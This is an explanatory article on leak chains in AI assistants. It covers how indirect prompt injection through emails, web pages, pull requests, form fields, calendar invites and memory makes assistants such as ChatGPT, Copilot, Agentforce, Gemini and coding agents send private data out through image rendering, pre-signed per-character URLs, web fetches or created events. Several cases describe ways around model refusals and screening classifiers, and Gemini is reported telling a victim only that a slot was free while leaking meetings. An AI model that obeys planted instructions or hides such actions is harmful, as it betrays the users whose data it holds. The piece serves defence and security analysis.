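# How Separate Flaws in AI Assistants Combine to Leak Data Through Rendering and Tools

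## What is a leak chain in an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a product built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies connect these models to mailboxes, file stores and the web so that people can ask questions about their own work, but the same connections can also carry data out. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of the system that holds it, and in an assistant it usually takes several weaknesses at once. For instance, the model might follow an instruction that a stranger planted in an email, and the chat window might then load a picture from the stranger's server. A leak chain is a sequence of weaknesses, called links, that together carry private data from an assistant to an outsider. Removing a necessary link stops the leak.

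### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, PowerPoint and other Microsoft office programs, what a supplier wrote about a contract. According to Microsoft's documentation of the product's architecture, Copilot first searches the employee's emails, chats and documents and adds what it finds to the question, a step called "grounding". It then sends the enlarged prompt to the model and passes the model's response back to the app. Before passing it back, according to a Microsoft training page, Copilot processes the response again, with further lookups and with security, compliance and privacy checks.

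Many assistants also have tools, which are functions the model can call, such as search, web fetch, email or code execution. The model writes the call, the surrounding software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. This can repeat for several rounds. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, call this a reasoning loop and warn that each round gives malicious data another opportunity to take over the plan. They add that if an assistant keeps a memory between conversations, an instruction that gets into the memory can affect later, unrelated requests.

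The last stage is rendering, which turns the model's text output into what the user sees, including images and clickable links. The employee sees only a question and an answer, but in between the model may have read a dozen messages, and anyone who knows the employee's address could have written one of them.

### Why the model cannot separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its source has no authority to give one. It is "indirect" when it arrives in an email, page or file that the assistant reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. A candidate who hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it is instructing a system they have no access to.

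Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed-in values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. An LLM has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved emails all go into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can mark the emails as data or train the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, but these measures only lower the chance that an attack succeeds. David C argues that they try to impose a distinction the technology does not have, so prompt injection may never be fully curable in the way SQL injection is. Díaz and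 colleagues, writing for a company that builds such models, acknowledge that current LLM architectures do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. David C objects that the name leads web developers to expect the same cure. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) worries about a different misreading. Many people use the term for jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its maker's rules, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. Developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection conclude that the problem belongs to the model's maker.

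A model does not always follow planted instructions. Its output varies from run to run, so the same text may fail once and succeed the next time. This makes testing awkward and makes a clean test result weak evidence of safety.

### The assistant as a confused deputy

A stranger's instruction matters mainly because the assistant carries it out with the user's permissions, not the stranger's. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of this problem. It describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the compiler could write to the system's billing file, where it recorded each customer's usage, but customers could not. A customer who named the billing file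 as the place for debugging output made the compiler overwrite the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions, not the customer's.

The compiler is the deputy, a program that has more authority than the person directing it and cannot tell on whose behalf it is using that authority. An assistant with access to a mailbox is in the same position. The sender of a hostile email cannot open the employee's files, but the assistant can. Microsoft stresses that Copilot reaches only data that the signed-in user may open, which limits the damage to what one person in the company can see. This does not stop a leak, because the access check passes each time, as it did for the compiler. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), accordingly groups prompt injection with confused-deputy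 attacks.

Hardy concluded that systems needed capabilities, tokens that name a resource and carry the permission to use it. A customer who had to hand over such a token for the debugging file would have had none for the billing file. David C doubts that such a clean solution exists for LLMs, which he calls "inherently confusable", because the model cannot reliably identify whose request it is serving. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, and to ask whether the system could survive that.

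### The three parts of a chain

Every leak chain needs a way in, access to private data, and a way out. The way in is any route by which an outsider's text reaches the model, such as incoming mail, a web page or a public comment on a software project. The private data can be in a mailbox or a file store, but access to the conversation itself is often enough. The way out is any feature that can carry data out, such as loading an image, making a web request, sending a message or sharing a file.

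Willison's "lethal trifecta" names the same conditions as properties of a system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. His earlier note about a programming assistant, *GitHub Copilot Chat*, gave a narrower version of the rule. It said that any chat interface that sees both private and untrusted data and displays Markdown images has an exfiltration vulnerability. GitHub fixed the problem by no longer displaying images from untrusted domains. The 2025 version covers any outward communication, not only images, which makes it the better rule now that assistants have so many tools.

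An assistant can have all three properties of the trifecta without having a working leak chain, if its interface blocks unknown images and its tools reach only approved destinations. A chain often has more than three links, because vendors put safeguards between the parts and an attacker has to get past each one on the path. The best-known chain of this sort is EchoLeak, which Google describes as a zero-click leak through image rendering. Zero-click means that the victim does nothing beyond normal use.

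The links in a leak chain tend to look harmless on their own. A model that follows an instruction in an email may just seem to be behaving oddly, while displaying pictures from any website and retrieving old mail are normal features. The flaw lies in the combination, which may not be any single team's responsibility. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, it may not even be a vendor's responsibility, because users can combine tools from different makers themselves. Sometimes one tool is enough, as in Willison's example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could leak the private material.

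He lists seventeen cases of the pattern in named products between April 2023 and June 2025, from ChatGPT and Google Bard to Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. He reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit, which stops that chain but leaves the model as open to injected instructions as before. Because the list collects researchers' demonstrations, it is good evidence that companies kept shipping the combination but provides little evidence about theft by criminals.

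Markdown is a plain-text notation for formatting, links and images that most chat interfaces convert to HTML, the language of web pages. An image in Markdown is little more than a caption and a URL. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains that, in Microsoft's chatbot, the browser automatically fetches the picture from the server named in that URL, and the server receives whatever text the URL contains. A model that can write Markdown can therefore trigger a network request by including an image in its reply.

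A Content Security Policy (CSP) is an allowlist that a website sends to the browser, naming the domains from which the page may load content. The browser blocks content from any other domain. Under a strict CSP, the browser won't load an image from an unlisted server, whatever the model wrote, but the policy doesn't control what a listed domain does with the requests it receives.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an attack that makes a trusted server fetch an address the attacker chose. This matters because some assistants fetch pages and images through the vendor's servers, where the browser's CSP doesn't apply.

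### Where the idea came from

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They noted that people had previously assumed a model's attacker was the person typing into it. They built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it tools to search, read the open web page, fetch a URL, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. All the tools returned prepared content, and the application could not contact any real system. They also tested Bing Chat, a live product, by placing instructions in the hidden comments of a page that its browser sidebar could read.

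Greshake and colleagues tested data theft by having Bing Chat try to learn a user's real name. The injected instructions told it only to get the name without arousing suspicion. It drew one of the researchers, who was playing a journalist, into conversation, then offered a hyperlink with the name encoded in it, which would leak the name if clicked. In the mock application, an injected email made the model read the address book and forward the same email to the contacts. Bing Chat also followed injected instructions throughout a conversation, and some requests that its filters blocked in the chat box worked when they came through a web page. In code completion, the third target, the injection worked much less well inside larger programs. The researchers reported demonstrations but no success rates, so the paper shows that these attacks are possible but not how reliable they are.

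*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, by the software engineer Roman Samoilenko, describes a way to leak data without the victim clicking a link. Willison (2023) drew attention to it on 14 April 2023. The victim copies text from a website, a script on the site adds a hidden instruction to the copied text, and the victim pastes it all into ChatGPT. The model then adds a one-pixel image to its answer, with material from the conversation in the image's URL, and the browser sends that material off when it loads the image. Samoilenko did not claim a single vulnerability but described the attack as a combination of tricks, which is close to the definition of a leak chain. He reported that the instructions sometimes failed because ChatGPT's output varied, and that earlier prompts and code were easy to extract but passwords and API keys (the credentials that programs use) were very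 difficult. He advised OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from replying with Markdown images at all.

SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found the same leak independently that spring, and that OpenAI at first called the behaviour a feature it did not plan to address. The makers of Bing Chat, Bard and Claude fixed similar issues. In December 2023 OpenAI began to check images in the web version of ChatGPT, but the attack still worked in the mobile apps.

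### Wu and colleagues: testing the joints

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Era in LLM Security*, shifted the analysis from the model to the system around it. They treated GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools from other companies) as a set of objects: the model, the sandbox where it runs code, the web tools, and the frontend that displays answers. For each flow of information within or between these objects, they asked what restriction should exist, whether OpenAI had implemented one, and whether an attacker could bypass it. The last question matters more here than in ordinary software because many of the restrictions are instructions to a model.

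Their findings differed by component:

| Component | Restriction they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Refusal to write external Markdown images | Present for direct requests; failed when the request came from a web page |
| Sandbox | Separation of files between chats | Absent; a file from a deleted chat was still readable in a new one |
| Web tools | User's confirmation before acting on a page's instructions | Present, but it did not establish that the confirmation came from the user |
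| Frontend | Check on the content of images | Absent; all 50 explicit or violent test images appeared |
| Frontend | Check on URLs before loading an image | Present and blocked a plain attempt, but rested on an assumption that outside content could undermine |

They then combined some of these weaknesses into one attack. The attacker controlled a single website and had no access to the user's account or input. When the user asked GPT-4 to open the site, hidden instructions on the page led the model to save the chat history through a document plugin. An image request then sent the document's address to the attacker. Because the request carried only the address, a limit on URL length would not have stopped the attack, however long the conversation was. The user saw no sign of the transfer.

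The leak did not use two of the five weaknesses, the shared sandbox files and the unfiltered images, so fixing either would have been sensible but would not have stopped it. A confirmation that only the user could give, or a reliable URL check, would have broken the chain.

Wu and colleagues repeated the attack with the eight most popular web-reading plugins, and it worked with all eight, so the weakness lay in how OpenAI had connected the parts and did not depend on any one plugin. The paper gives one verdict per plugin and no number of attempts, so the result is a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed. The attack also needed the victim to have a document plugin switched on and to send the model to the attacker's site. The researchers reported the vulnerabilities to OpenAI and limited their claims to the GPT-4 system as they found it.

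## How can displaying an answer send data out?

Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT and the one that Wu and colleagues built on GPT-4 both ended with an image. Leak chains often end with an image because a web page contains only the URLs of its pictures, so the browser has to request each picture separately.

### From a line of text to a request

Suppose an injected instruction tells the model to end its answer with a picture and to add a customer's account number to the picture's URL. The model writes one line of Markdown, which is only text, so nothing has left the system yet. The chat interface then turns the line into an HTML image element, and the browser requests the picture as it would on any other page. The request includes the account number, and the server records it in its log.

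The attacker's server already has the data by the time it replies. It can return a real picture, a transparent pixel or an error, so the user sees a picture, an empty space or, at worst, a broken-image icon. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent the leak, because encryption protects a request from eavesdroppers along the way and here the attacker owns the destination.

A safeguard therefore has to act before the browser receives the image element. This is harder in interfaces that display an answer while the model is still writing it, because a check on the finished answer may come too late.

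### Fetches with and without a click

By contrast, a browser does not contact the server behind a hyperlink until someone clicks it. When Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat encode a user's name in a hyperlink, the leak depended on that click. This requirement offers only a little protection, because a link's label need not match its destination and the user may trust a link from an assistant that has probably been helpful all day. One click sends everything in the URL, even if the user closes the page immediately.

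Some software also fetches hyperlinks without a click. Many messaging apps preview a hyperlink as soon as it appears in a conversation, showing the page's title and perhaps a thumbnail. The app or its maker's server requests the page to create the preview, and the request contains the full URL. An assistant that posts its answers in such an app can therefore leak data through an ordinary hyperlink, even if its makers have removed every image. The fetch may come from the messaging company's servers, where neither the user's browser nor the employer's network can block it. If previews are turned off for messages that the assistant writes, a hyperlink can leak data only when someone clicks it.

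### How much a URL has to carry

A vendor that wants to keep displaying external images might limit the length of image URLs, which helps against bulk theft. If each URL had room for 200 characters of stolen text, stealing a million characters of email would take at least 5,000 requests, which monitoring should detect.

The limit offers almost no protection for small secrets, however. A six-digit one-time login code fits under any limit that still allows ordinary image URLs, and many passwords and API keys are not much longer. The attacker can also store most of the data elsewhere and send only a pointer to it, as Wu and colleagues did with the address of a document.

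Even a rule that left no room for free text in URLs would not stop the leak if the attacker could prepare URLs in advance. Suppose the attacker's server hosts ten pictures, one for each digit. The model displays the pictures for a six-digit code in order, and the server recovers the code from the order of the requests. A choice among N prepared URLs carries log₂ N bits of information, so each request carries about 3.3 bits, and six carry the 19.9 bits needed to identify one code from a million. With only two pictures, one for 0 and one for 1, the same code would take twenty requests. A length limit does not stop an outsider's text from influencing which URLs the browser fetches.

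### The usual repairs

The simplest fix is to display no external images. The interface drops the image or shows it as plain text, so the browser doesn't request it from an outside server. Users lose any legitimate pictures, which is a small loss for most office questions. The fix doesn't cover hyperlinks, and the vendor has to apply it separately to every screen that displays the answer.

Vendors can go further and support only a safe subset of Markdown, keeping headings, lists and bold text and discarding anything that can load content. Catching all such content is difficult because many Markdown renderers also accept raw HTML, so an image written in HTML can get past a filter that looks only for Markdown's image notation. It is safer to convert the answer to HTML before filtering it, because the filter then checks what the browser will load.

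An image proxy is a server that fetches images on the user's behalf. It hides the user's network address from outside sites and lets the vendor inspect what comes back. On its own it does little to stop exfiltration, since it requests whatever URL the model wrote, including any stolen text in it. The vendor also needs to restrict which URLs the proxy will accept.

A CSP is a useful second layer because the browser enforces it on anything a filter missed, but it has several gaps. It controls what a page loads, so it normally does not stop a user from clicking through to another site. An app that displays answers outside a browser may not apply a CSP. Every domain on the list also has to stay trustworthy. A listed service might fetch addresses for outsiders, as Microsoft's relay services did in EchoLeak, or a listed domain might change hands.

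In 2025 researchers demonstrated leaks through two products that already had a CSP. GitHub's also had an image proxy with a strict rule.

### CamoLeak: the proxy as the exit

GitHub hosts software projects, many of them private, and its Copilot Chat answers questions about them on the website. GitHub's CSP blocked images from domains that GitHub did not own, but project pages can still show outside images through GitHub's image proxy, Camo. When someone saves a Markdown file with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's URL with one on its own domain that includes a cryptographic signature. When a reader's browser requests the image, Camo checks the signature, fetches the original and passes it on. A model cannot compute a valid signature, so it cannot generate a working Camo URL that contains stolen text.

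Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how one of the company's own researchers got around this in June 2025. The researcher put instructions in a pull request's description, inside a comment that GitHub does not show to readers. When a different user asked Copilot about the pull request, Copilot read the comment and had access to that user's private repositories. In the researcher's first version, the instructions made Copilot encode private code in a hyperlink, and the victim had to click it.

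To remove the need for a click, the researcher had GitHub sign one image URL in advance for each letter and symbol, and put them all in the hidden comment. Copilot then spelled out the private text as a row of images. The victim's browser requested them in order, Camo found a valid signature on each, and the researcher's server received one request per character. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing unusual.

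Both safeguards worked as GitHub designed them. The browser contacted only GitHub's domain, and Camo accepted only URLs that GitHub had signed. The choice and order of the images encoded the stolen text, as with the ten digits above. GitHub's signature proved where a URL came from, but not whether the image was being displayed to leak data.

Legit Security used the attack to extract the description of an undisclosed vulnerability in a private project. In another test, Copilot searched the victim's code for a cloud access key and sent out the result. The report gives no success rate. The method is slow because it needs one request per character, so it is poorly suited to copying a large codebase but adequate for stealing a key.

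By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off all image rendering in Copilot Chat. According to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*, GitHub also blocked this use of Camo. Turning off images was the broader change because it doesn't require GitHub to predict other ways to abuse the proxy.

Legit Security, which discovered CamoLeak, gives it a score of 9.6 on CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 scale for the severity of a software vulnerability. It does not list a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. Some pages about CamoLeak mistakenly attach CVE-2025-59145, which refers to a compromised JavaScript package. The official record is MITRE's *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), and NVD's *CVE-2025-59145*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes it as embedded malicious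 code. The CVE record therefore does not corroborate the 9.6 score.

### ForcedLeak: the domain that expired

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store their contacts and sales records. Its Agentforce product lets them build AI agents that work on those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website, and whatever a visitor types there goes into the CRM as a new lead, or potential customer. Anyone on the internet can therefore write text that an agent will later read.

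Noma Security found the chain and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a forum repost of Noma's report. The form's name, company and email fields accepted between 40 and 80 characters, but the description field accepted 42,000, which left plenty of room for instructions. The planted text did nothing until an employee asked the agent to check the lead and answer its questions, an ordinary request in a sales department. The agent then followed the visitor's instructions along with the employee's. It collected other leads' email addresses and added them to the URL of an HTML image.

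Salesforce's CSP should have blocked that image, but its list of permitted image sources still included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers bought the domain for $5, and the addresses arrived in their server's log.

Noma lists four weaknesses: loose limits on what the agent would answer, unchecked form input, the outdated CSP entry and the predictable way employees ask about leads. Noma showed the first by asking the agent which colour red and yellow make, and the agent answered. But limiting the agent to sales topics would probably not have stopped the leak, because a request for leads' email addresses is a sales topic. Checking the form's input might have caught this particular text, though a determined attacker could reword it. Noma singles out the outdated entry, and Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma as saying that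 without the CSP bypass exfiltration "would have been impossible". The entry therefore fits the definition of a necessary link, at least for the path that Noma built. It was also the easiest weakness to remove, since Salesforce only had to renew a domain or delete a line.

Salesforce also regained control of the domain, as SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports. According to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, Salesforce first audited and corrected the CSP, then added Trusted URLs, a mechanism that stops agents from producing URLs that point to unapproved domains. This mechanism is broader than a CSP because it applies to hyperlinks as well as images. Salesforce's alert, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), describes Trusted URLs as protection for when a prompt injection has already succeeded.

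Enforcement began on 8 September 2025. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to list every external domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes the same approach in a related product, which removes URLs from answers until an administrator approves their domains. Each customer now has to maintain its own allowlist and check from time to time who owns each domain on it, because domains can expire.

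ForcedLeak's published CVSS score is 9.4. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* notes that the first rating was 9.1.

### The same flaw in coding assistants

In 2024, GitHub fixed the image leak in its assistant for the VS Code editor, but makers of other coding assistants later shipped the same flaw. A leak from these tools can be serious because they run on a developer's own machine, often in the same folder as a ".env" file, where developers commonly keep a project's passwords and keys.

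Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* describes two tests on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. The first reused a demonstration written for other products, which worked on Amp without changes. The instructions were on a web page, and Amp sent out earlier parts of the conversation when it displayed an image. In the second test, the instructions were in a comment in a source file. Amp read secrets from the ".env" file and leaked them, so the private data did not have to be in the conversation beforehand. The underlying model refused some plain requests to read and send secrets, but the researcher found a wording that worked. Neither test needed the user's approval.

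VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* describes two versions of a data leak in Continue, an open-source assistant for VS Code. When the planted text was in a local file, the user only had to ask for an analysis of that file, and the leak followed with no further action. When the text was on a web page, Continue asked for permission before fetching the page. VerSprite calls this second case one-click, although the click approves a fetch and does not open a hyperlink. The permission step is weak protection here, because the user has just asked for that page and has good reason to approve the fetch. Continue's fix asks at a better point, just before an external image loads, but it still relies on the user to recognise a suspicious request.

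Embrace The Red's *Cline* reports the same kind of flaw in Cline, another popular coding agent. The researcher withheld the central part of the demonstration because the project had not fixed the flaw. Users can reduce the risk by requiring approval for each file the agent reads, but this does not protect anything already in the conversation.

GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-22551* (2026) describes the same pattern in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors. Theia's AI chat loaded images from any external address, and the planted text came from a malicious workspace (the folder of project files that a developer opens).

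| Product | Reported or published | State of the repair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amp | Reported 14 June 2025 | Fixed soon afterwards; users should run the latest version | Embrace The Red |
| Continue | Reported 20 August 2025 | Fixed the next day in pre-release 1.1.80, which asks before loading external images and restricts access to certain files | VerSprite |
| Cline | Reported 29 May 2025 | Unfixed more than 90 days later, when the researcher published | Embrace The Red |
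| Eclipse Theia | Advisory dated 18 June 2026 | Mitigated in version 1.71.0, which disables AI features in untrusted workspaces | GitLab |

The Cline entry describes the situation in late August 2025 at the earliest, so users can check the project's release notes for a later fix. Theia's fix keeps the model away from untrusted project files, whereas Continue's adds a check at the point where data could leave.

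Some makers do not consider the behaviour a flaw. Willison quotes a researcher who reported an image leak in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and says that Google classed it as intended behaviour.

### A leak that waits for the developer

In each case so far, the person whose assistant read the planted text was also the person whose browser or editor sent the data. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a chain in which these are two different people. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can review past conversations in a log viewer on OpenAI's website, and that viewer rendered Markdown in the model's answers, including external images.

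PromptArmor built a mock tool for the identity checks that banks run on new customers. The tool combined a customer's personal details with material from the web, and one web source contained an injected instruction. The model followed it and wrote an answer with an image whose URL included the customer's details. A second model that screened answers blocked this one, so the user never saw the image and nothing leaked.

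But OpenAI's log still held the original answer. When a developer opened the flagged conversation, the log viewer rendered the image, and the developer's browser sent the customer's details to the attacker's server. The safeguard had made this more likely, since developers go back to read blocked answers. A user's complaint can have the same effect. PromptArmor points out that an app that strips images from its answers may leave an odd, empty reply, and a user who marks it as bad may send it for review.

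The app's developers could not have fixed this in their own code. A CSP on their site, a Markdown filter or plain-text display would each have protected their users, but none of them applies to a page on OpenAI's website. Any place that displays stored answers, such as a support ticket or an audit dashboard, needs the same protection as the chat window.

PromptArmor submitted its report on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd's reviewers closed it on 4 December as not applicable. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI said it had not seen the original report and confirmed the vulnerability. OpenAI reopened the report on 22 January 2026 and indicated that a fix was under way. Until they confirm that the fix has reached their log viewer, developers who review flagged answers can read them as raw text in a tool that does not load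 images.

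## How can a tool send data out when nothing is displayed?

The leaks through CamoLeak, ForcedLeak and OpenAI's log viewer happened only when a screen displayed the model's answer. A tool call can send data out before any answer is displayed, so turning off images does not prevent this kind of leak.

Data can leave through tools in four main ways. A web-fetch tool can request a URL that contains the data. A tool that creates things, such as calendar events, can put the data somewhere the attacker can read it. A code sandbox, where the assistant runs programs, can upload a file to an approved service. The sandbox can also leak data through background services that weren't meant to carry messages, such as a store of software packages. Since June 2025, security companies have demonstrated each of these in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

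### ShadowLeak: a fetch from OpenAI's servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that searches the web and any connected accounts, then writes a report. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a leak through it that requires no click from the user. Radware connected the agent to a Gmail inbox that contained a message from human resources with an employee's name and address. The inbox also contained an attacker's email with instructions for the agent, which a sender can hide from a human reader, for example as white text on a white background. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read both messages and then opened a URL on the attacker's server that included the name and address. It did not ask for confirmation, and the chat window displayed nothing.

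Radware needed several attempts to get this far. Its first emails asked the agent outright to send the details to an outside URL, and the agent refused. Emails that presented the transfer as the user's own wish also failed. The agent treated the URL as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it. Radware points out that getting the agent to open a URL itself was much harder than causing an image leak, which only requires the model to write a URL into its answer.

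Later versions of the email got the request through on some runs, though sometimes without the stolen details. The agent still would not put plain personal data into a URL, but it agreed to encode the data first. Radware infers that the encoded string then appeared harmless to the software checking the request. A filter that searches outgoing requests for names or addresses would miss the encoded data.

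Radware reports a 100% success rate for the final version in repeated tests, but not how many tests it ran. By then, the researchers had revised the email many times and had seen parts of ChatGPT's reasoning while doing so. The figure is therefore some evidence that a finished attack can be reliable, but little evidence of how easily someone could write one.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but says it is more effective to monitor whether the agent's actions still match the user's request. Radware was preparing to sell a product that does this kind of monitoring.

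### What the employer's network can see

When an image leaks data, the victim's own computer usually sends the request. The browser can enforce a CSP, and an employer's web gateway, which filters staff web traffic, can log the request or block its destination. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers. The employee's laptop had an encrypted connection to ChatGPT, and the traffic on it looked like any other conversation.

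The stolen email did not have to pass through the laptop either, because ChatGPT's Gmail connector reads the mailbox from OpenAI's servers. No software on the employer's network or devices could detect the data leaving. The mail provider's access records might show that ChatGPT had opened some messages, but the employee had asked it to do that.

OpenAI had already restricted which domains ChatGPT could load images from in the chat window. Radware saw no comparable restriction on the URLs that the agent's browsing tool could open, so an attacker could have the data sent to any server.

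Radware argues that the same attack would work through any connector that gives Deep Research outside text, such as shared files, meeting invitations, chat messages or GitHub issue descriptions. This is plausible because the model reads all such text the same way, but the ShadowLeak demonstration covered only Gmail.

### ZombieAgent: choosing among ready-made URLs

To stop leaks of this sort, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as it had received them. ChatGPT would not add anything to a URL, even when told to, so an attacker could no longer have it attach a name and address, as ShadowLeak had.

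Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how one of the ShadowLeak researchers leaked data without making ChatGPT break its rule against altering URLs. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made URL for each letter, each digit and the space character. It instructed ChatGPT to open the URLs that spelled out the stolen text, and the attacker's server recovered the text from the requests.

CamoLeak used the same method with images. The calculation for the ten pictures therefore applies here too, and with Radware's set of 37 characters each request carries up to 5.2 bits. If the attacker can supply more URLs, the assistant needs to open fewer of them:

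| Ready-made URLs | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |

With a limit of five fetches per answer, 37 URLs can still carry about 26 bits, and the code needs only 19.9. A vendor would also have to limit how many URLs the assistant can take from one untrusted source. Even a single URL carries one bit, depending on whether the assistant opens it, which is enough to tell an outsider whether an inbox mentions a takeover bid.

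As with CamoLeak, leaking one character per request is far too slow for long documents, so OpenAI's rule limited the rate of the leak but did not stop it.

Requests may not arrive in the order the agent makes them. To keep the characters in order, Radware used a separate URL for each character in each position, so a block of ten letters or digits needed 360 URLs. It also converted everything to lower case, which does little harm to a name or an address but would corrupt a case-sensitive password. A larger set of URLs would have preserved case.

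The rule depended on whether someone had supplied the URL, and a URL in the attacker's email met that condition. Preventing the leak would require keeping untrusted text from influencing which outside URLs the assistant opens. For instance, the assistant could open only URLs the user had typed, but users would then lose much of the convenience of an agent that browses for them.

### A leak that continues in the next conversation

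The ZombieAgent work also covered ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had foreseen that an attacker might plant instructions there, so it had two safeguards. A chat that used connectors could not then use the memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's URL that came from the memory.

Radware found that the first rule worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. The researchers put instructions in a file, and ChatGPT saved them to memory when the user shared the file. The instructions told ChatGPT to read a particular email whenever the user sent a message, and to do what the email said. The URLs were in the email and not in memory, so the second rule did not apply.

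The user had to share the file only once, and the leak then continued in new chats. Radware also had ChatGPT save sensitive information to memory as the user mentioned it, which gave the attacker more to collect later. In another test, the researchers altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading health advice. Blocking outgoing requests would not have prevented that harm, because the attack did not need to send any data out.

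Radware also showed how the attack could spread. The email made ChatGPT send out addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server then sent the same email to those people. This makes the attack more dangerous than an ordinary leak, because each victim's inbox can supply the next targets.

Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which reproduced them four days later. OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after the first report. Radware again gives a success rate of 100% without saying how many attempts it made, although here Bugcrowd's reproduction provides some independent support.

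### Gemini: a calendar event as the exit

An assistant can also leak data without contacting an outside server. In January 2026 the security company Miggo published an attack chain against Gemini, Google's assistant, that began and ended in Google Calendar. An attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, which made Gemini read all the relevant events, including the attacker's.

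Gemini then created a new event and wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings in its description. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Gemini's reply to the victim, which said only that the time slot was free. The attacker could read the summary if the company's calendar settings made the new event visible to them.

SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes this as a bypass of Calendar's privacy controls. Those controls stopped the attacker from opening the private meetings, but Gemini could open them because it was acting for the victim, and it could also create events. This is another example of the confused-deputy problem, with the attacker supplying an invitation instead of a file name.

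Google used a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) reports that the model missed these instructions because they looked harmless. Each one was harmless on its own, since people regularly ask an assistant to summarise their meetings or create an event. The danger came from who had written the request and who could read the result, which a model that examines only the wording is unlikely to detect.

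Security Boulevard quotes Miggo as saying that the attacker could see the new event in "many" enterprise configurations, while SiliconANGLE writes "some". Neither gives a number. The leak depends on the sharing settings, which the customer's administrators control, so two companies using the same version of Gemini could have faced different risks.

A list of approved domains would not have helped, because the data never left Google's service. Asking the user to confirm each new event might have helped if the confirmation showed the full description, because the victim would then have seen the summary before anyone else could. Google confirmed Miggo's findings and mitigated the flaw.

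### Claudy Day: an approved server and the attacker's account

*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes a chain of three flaws that Oasis Security found in Claude.ai, the web version of Anthropic's assistant. The chain worked in a default session, without a connected mailbox or extra tools, because Claude could search the user's earlier conversations, which may cover their health, finances or business plans.

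The attack started with a feature that lets a URL open a new chat with a question already typed. An attacker could hide extra text in the URL, so that the victim saw only a harmless question but Claude also received the hidden text. This is harder for a model to resist than an instruction in an email, because the software can mark an email as outside content, whereas the hidden text arrived as part of the user's own message.

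The victim had to open the URL and then press Enter. The hidden text then became visible in the conversation, but the data could already have been sent by that point. Another flaw, an open redirect on claude.com, made it easier to get the victim to the page. An open redirect forwards visitors from a trusted address to any site the attacker chooses. Luz found that the redirect could make a search advertisement appear to point to Anthropic's own site.

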